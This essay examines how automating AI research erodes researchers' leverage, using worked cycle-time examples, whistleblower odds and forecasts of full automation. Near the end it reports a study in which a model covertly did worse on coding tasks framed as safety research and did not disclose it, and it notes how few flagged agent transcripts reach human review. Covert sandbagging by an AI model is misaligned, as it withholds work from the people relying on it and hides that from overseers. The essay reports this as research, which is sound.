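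AI is getting better at judging results. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of comparisons, and from the best model of April 2026 in 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher went wrong, these figures do not show that models generally have better judgment than researchers.

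Someone must also decide which projects get compute. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that this decision is a matter of office politics, in which people push their own ideas and managers settle disagreements, and that it will be much harder to automate than coding.

**Taking responsibility** is different from the other tasks because a more capable model still might not be able to do it. A court can question the executive who approved a release, and a board can fire him. Anyone whose signature a company needs has some leverage, as the directors of the weapons laboratories did.

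### Ten tasks in a row

Automation can give some researchers more leverage while making others dispensable. Suppose, for example, that a research cycle consists of ten tasks, each of which takes a different group one day. Each task needs the result of the one before it, and a new cycle starts only when the previous cycle has finished. The cycle takes ten days, and any group can stop it by refusing to work.

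If AI does nine of the tasks at ten times the speed, the cycle takes 9 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.9 days. The remaining human task grows from 10% of the cycle to 1 ÷ 1.9, or 53%. Even if AI did the other nine tasks instantly, the cycle would still take a day. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) describes a real case at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

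The table shows what the company would lose if the last group stopped work for ten days. It includes a case in which one automated task is a training run that takes a full day on the available chips.

| | Length of cycle | Last human task's share | Cycles lost in a ten-day stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all ten tasks | 10 days | 10% | 1 |
| AI does nine | 1.9 days | 53% | 5.3 |
| AI does nine, but one is a day-long training run | 2.8 days | 36% | 3.6 |
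| AI does all ten | 1 day | 0% | 0 |

After AI takes over the nine tasks, the tenth group matters more than before. The other nine groups lose their leverage over the company, because they could all walk out without delaying anything.

The tenth group's pressure on the company may grow less than the table suggests, because members of the other nine groups know how the research works and some could probably learn the last task. If each month of lost work harms the company 5.3 times as much but replacing the group takes half as long, the pressure is about 2.6 times what it was.

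The company also has a stronger reason to automate the last task. When people did everything, doing that task ten times faster would have shortened the cycle by 9%. Now it would shorten the cycle from 1.9 days to 1 day, or by 47%. Once AI can do the task, nobody can slow the research by refusing to work, so the researchers' leverage ends. Anthropic is already working on its code-review bottleneck. It estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

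#### If one kind of work can replace another

The example assumes that every task is essential. In practice, the company may be able to make up for poor judgment by running more experiments. Suppose the last group chooses which experiment to run, and half its choices succeed. A model takes a tenth of a day to choose, but only one in ten of its choices succeeds.

When people choose the experiments, the company needs an average of two 1.9-day cycles, or 3.8 days, for each success, compared with ten one-day cycles when the model chooses. But if the company can run ten of the model's cycles at the same time, it averages one success a day. It can then do without the researchers, even though they are still five times as good at choosing experiments.

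#### If compute is the limit

Running ten cycles at once takes ten times the compute. A company with enough chips for only one would be much better off keeping the researchers, who would produce a success in 3.8 days instead of ten. A shortage of compute therefore protects people whose judgment avoids wasted experiments. But it also makes a stoppage less damaging, because waiting for chips takes up more of the cycle, as in the case of the day-long training run. Some leverage would pass from researchers to whoever supplies or allocates the chips.

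Outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to either case. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible ones, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

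#### If new tasks keep appearing

Some experts at the CSET workshop expected that AI would take over existing tasks, but that further progress would keep requiring new kinds of work that only people could do. Toner and colleagues call this the "expanding pie" model. In this model, researchers as a group would keep their leverage, although it would move to whoever learned the new tasks first.

Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether companies lay off junior engineers while hiring research scientists. Anthropic was still growing fast in September 2026, so its total headcount does not show that it is replacing people. But Toner and colleagues also warn that evidence from staffing may come late, because a company could sideline its researchers before it stopped employing them.

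### Is staff leverage about to expire?

In early 2026, just after the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, an online essay argued that people who care about AI safety had at most 12 months of leverage left. A threat to leave works only if it creates a problem the company can't solve otherwise. If AI could already do 40% of a junior safety researcher's job, and that share was growing quickly, the threat would soon stop working. The essay estimated that safety researchers would be scarce for another 12 to 18 months.

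The essay also predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would go public within 6 to 18 months. Executives would then answer to many investors who wanted growth, and would have less reason to please their staff. It recommended using the remaining time to make safety part of how businesses certify, insure and buy AI products, so that AI companies would have a commercial reason to maintain it.

Some readers replied that safety researchers had no leverage to lose. One suggested that companies might fund safety research only to please their best capabilities researchers, who make models more powerful. If so, automating safety research would change little, and the balance would shift only when AI could replace the capabilities researchers. Another reader insisted that safety researchers did have leverage. A further objection was that once AI can do such complex work alone, it may be too late for safety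 research to matter.

Later events partly support the first reply. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October with no visible delay to its models. But a company that won't release untested models can't easily do without all its testers at once.

The effect of 40% automation on leverage also depends on how many researchers resign. Suppose ten researchers share a job and AI takes over 40% of it. Six people can now do the rest, so four could resign without slowing the work. If all ten left, the company would still be missing 60% of the work it needed. Partial automation therefore weakens small protests most, and nearly all the AI researchers who have resigned in protest did so alone or in small groups.

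The essay's two claims about safety work are hard to reconcile. It argues that safety would be among the last things AI could fully take over, because people can't safely rely on models to check other models. If that is right, companies that care about the result should need human safety researchers for longer than 12 to 18 months. The essay's argument about public shareholders doesn't depend on automation, and may be the stronger argument.

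### Fewer insiders, fewer witnesses

Researchers who can't slow a project down can still warn outsiders about it, and the signers of the 2024 "right to warn" letter wanted companies to allow this. If AI does the research, fewer employees will know enough about the project to warn anyone.

Suppose each of the ten groups in the earlier example has 20 members, and each person has a 1% chance of reporting serious wrongdoing. With all 200 people involved, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With only the last group left, it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real people influence one another. A small group is also easier to select for loyalty, pay off or intimidate.

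People already see only a tiny part of what AI agents do. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further checks and send roughly 50 of them to human reviewers, according to IT之家.

Outside inspectors could replace some of the lost witnesses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk staff. But inspectors depend on the company's permission. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and acknowledge the redactions, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal.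 A subpoena could get the evidence to legislators without Anthropic's consent.

A company could also assign AI systems to audit its research, or move displaced researchers into oversight. Those researchers would be useful as witnesses, but the company could cut their jobs without delaying its next model.

### When might the last task go?

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance of AI research with no people involved by the end of 2028. He thinks AI can already automate much or all of the engineering but can't yet produce radically new ideas. He doubts it needs to, because most progress comes from making a working system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

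OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of 2027. Even a straight line from zero in February 2026 to 26% in August would reach 100% around January 2028. But that line is drawn from only two data points, and the percentages count work that AI leads under supervision. The remaining tasks may also be harder than the first 26%.

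Other forecasters expect less from automation. Hyperdimensional describes a possible future in which human researchers have already found most of the practical ways to make AI more efficient. Automated researchers might then raise the yearly gain from 400% to only 480%.

Recent forecasts have tended to be too slow. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. METR thought it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these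 capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. This is probably least true of AI companies. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from almost none to about a quarter in six months, and its staff know the models better than any customer does. The argument is more convincing when applied to responsibility, since a company's directors, insurers and regulators may all want a person to approve important decisions even after AI can do the technical work.

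A researcher can lose leverage long before full automation, once AI can do that researcher's job with help from the remaining colleagues and at a cost the company will accept.

### Comparison with weapons codes

Weapons laboratories also turned their experts' knowledge into software, but much more slowly, and after decades they still relied on designers' judgment.

*Four views of AI automation* points out that an AI company can record what its researchers do and train models to do the same. These recordings may capture some skills that the researchers never put into words. They won't always show why someone rejected an idea, but the company can collect far more examples than any apprentice could watch.

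The other difference is that an AI company owns a substitute for its researchers. Weapons laboratories owned their codes, but they still needed people to use them, and a designer's successor might also object to a project. An AI company's model can do some of the research itself, and the company can make as many copies as its compute allows and retrain the model if it refuses a task. Researchers who leave can pay to use a public version, which might help them start a rival company, but their old employer may have a stronger, unreleased one.

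An AI model that could replace researchers will not necessarily do the work it is given. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse on the safety tasks. A company that had replaced its safety researchers with such a model might not notice that less safety work was getting done.

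People can also lose skills they no longer use. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing. Bomb designers had a similar problem during the testing pause of 1958 to 1961. If most AI researchers forget how to work without the models, the few who can still diagnose a failed system may become very hard to replace.
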